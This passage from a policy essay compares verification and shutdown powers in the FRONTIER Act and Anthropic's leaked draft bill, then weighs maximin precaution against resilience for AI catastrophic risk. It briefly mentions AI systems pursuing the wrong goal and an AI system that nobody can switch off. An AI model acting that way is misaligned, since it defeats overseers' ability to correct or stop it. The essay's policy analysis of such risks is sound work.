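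The bill's test for an acceptable model makes the decision depend again on the probability that experts disagree about. The benefits have to outweigh the catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both. Suppose a model would bring $30 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe. It passes if the probability of catastrophe is below 3%, but the hypothetical panel's estimates run from 0.1% to 50%, so its members would disagree about whether the model passes.

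Independent verification organisations would apply this test, and each of the largest developers would hire its own. If ten verifiers held the views of the ten experts, six would reject the model and four would accept it, and the company would need to hire only one of the four. The bill tries to prevent this by licensing verifiers, requiring them to be independent of the industry, and revoking the licence of any that approves models with inadequate safeguards. These protections are useful, but it may take a long time to expose a lenient verifier, because years without a disaster are weak evidence of safety, as they were for *Challenger*.

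Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, would make verification weaker. Evaluators could certify themselves, and LawAI's Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price, as Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports. The two texts also differ over how the government could stop a dangerous model:

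| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary, whom the developer can challenge | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What the government must show | A present or impending catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| When it must persuade someone else | At a hearing, if the developer asks for one | Before the court will block the model |
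| Who checks the models | Licensed verifiers | Evaluators who certify themselves |

Both proposals put the burden of proof on the government, but at different times. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for renewable 90-day periods on a full one. Under Anthropic's draft, people could keep using the model while the two sides argued. This difference can matter a lot. In the fight over benzene, the old limit stayed in force for the nine years that American regulators needed to make their case.

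In court, the Commerce Department could call Geoffrey Hinton and the company could call Yann LeCun. The judge would have to decide between them "without deference" to the government or the evaluators, and a resistant rule tries to avoid that kind of choice. But the word "imminent" would make many forecasts irrelevant. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10% but considers present models low-risk, so his evidence would probably help the company. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face fell far short of 50 deaths, so it probably wouldn't have met the test either. Supporters of regulation could bring their most alarming experts and still lose, so the draft resists exaggerated fear much better than exaggerated reassurance.

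There is a serious argument for involving a judge, because officials also choose experts selectively, as Chris Wright did with his climate panel. A president who disliked a company could use one frightening forecast as a pretext for shutting down its product. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft with that danger in mind, having been a target of the government itself. But he cites Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who noticed that the draft would require the court to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. One more sentence could correct that without giving officials more power.

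An Anthropic spokesperson defended the company's draft bill as containing "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After several days of criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

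Both texts would override the parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law that cover catastrophic risk, so an industry that dislikes strict state rules can gain a lot from a mild federal one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act that would have let states regulate again after three years. Such an expiry date is a good safeguard in a field that changes so fast. Another problem with Anthropic's draft is that it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could update the rules.

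LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. It will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes a new bipartisan House group on AI safety and quotes Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican, who complains that technology executives write the laws that regulate them. Anthropic's draft is a fair example of this, though the criticism it received suggests that other people read such drafts closely.

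### Reports for every government

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is AI's nearest equivalent to the IPCC. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, which came out in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report summarises research and recommends no policies. Its editors also published two short updates in late 2025, because the field was changing too fast for a yearly report.

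The first edition, from January 2025, recorded that some experts think loss of control is implausible, some think it likely, and some think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. That description is fair, but a legislator can't learn from it how many experts hold each view. A lobbyist and a campaigner can therefore cite the same respected report, one for the first view and the other for the second. A table of the experts' estimates, with the exact question they were asked, would be harder to misuse.

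The United Nations has created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American opposition, and asked them for a yearly summary that informs policy without prescribing it. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, so one government or company can't fill the panel. But a single summary from 40 people with different views can easily be worded so cautiously that it leaves out the extremes, as the IPCC's 2007 report did with ice sheets. Publishing members' separate estimates alongside the summary would reduce that risk.

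Neither body can make a government do anything. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries have proposed an international organisation to monitor AI safety. The EU supports the idea, while the American government opposes international AI rules.

### Precaution and resilience

Some people think governments should plan for the worst instead of waiting for better estimates. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, by the law professor Tokson (2024), recommends a "maximin" strategy for AI, in which a government picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

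Suppose a regulation costs $60 billion and prevents a fifth of the harm from a $1 trillion catastrophe. The worst case is a $1 trillion loss without the regulation and an $860 billion loss with it ($800 billion in harm plus the $60 billion cost). A government that follows maximin therefore adopts the regulation, whichever experts it has heard. It would do so even if the true probability of the catastrophe were 0.1%, in which case the regulation would lose $59.8 billion on average.

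So maximin is highly resistant to selective quoting about probabilities. The contest moves to the list of scenarios:

| Scenario | Loss without the rule | Loss with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI is safe | $0 | $60 billion |
| AI is dangerous | $1,000 billion | $860 billion |
| The rule lets a more reckless country take the lead and cause a catastrophe | $0 | $1,060 billion |

With only the first two scenarios, the government adopts the rule. If an opponent gets the third added, the worst case with the rule becomes worse than the worst case without it, and the government rejects the rule. The opponent only has to show that the third scenario could happen, not that it is likely. Opponents of a pause in AI development already warn about losing to China, and they can use precaution to argue against regulation as easily as supporters can use it to argue in favour.

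Tokson limits his claim to "nontrivial" risks, which excludes far-fetched scenarios. But someone has to decide which risks are trivial, and that restarts the argument over experts. He cites as evidence that a majority of AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or its equivalent. That is true for AI Impacts' question about loss of control, but not for the question that all respondents answered.

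He also replies to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody can meaningfully estimate the risk. People can look at how AI has outperformed humans at narrower tasks, at cases where AI systems pursued the wrong goal, and at species that died out after a more capable one arrived. They can then estimate the probability of each of the three steps and multiply them. This is a reasonable way to think about something unprecedented, but it leaves plenty of room to disagree. Estimates of 20%, 10% and 5% give a risk of 0.1%, while estimates of 90%, 60% and 50% give 27%.

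Tokson is more persuasive when he makes the simpler point that governments have often acted on risks they couldn't calculate, such as pandemics. He accepts that a particular rule may still cost more than it is worth, and he was defending SB 1047, not a ban.

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. They start from the principle that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Instead of such restrictions, their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* proposes resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm whatever AI turns out to do. A government would strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and keep many people able to study and use AI, so that safety didn't depend on a few companies never making a mistake. Tokson objects that Narayanan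 and Kapoor's principle would rule out a great many existing laws.

In the earlier example, even a perfect AI law could remove only half a percentage point from a 1.5% chance of an engineered pandemic. A resilience programme that halved the danger from every engineered pandemic, perhaps by checking orders for synthetic DNA and making vaccines faster, would remove 0.75 points. It would be worth having even if AI turned out to add nothing to the risk, so sceptics of AI risk have little reason to oppose it.

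The main limitation of resilience is that a society has to survive a disaster to recover from it. Better hospitals and cyber defences work well against many attacks, but they may not help against an AI system that nobody can switch off. Praising resilience can also be a way to delay if a government then spends nothing on it. A government can guard against this by setting a budget, a deadline and a result that outsiders can check.

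Precautionary rules can be abused in a different way. A strict licence can protect large companies from smaller rivals, and a government with a vague power to stop dangerous models can use that power against a company that has annoyed it. These dangers grow with the cost of the rule and the discretion it gives officials, so they are a much better argument against an open-ended power to ban than against a duty to report. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which are also on Casper and colleagues' list.
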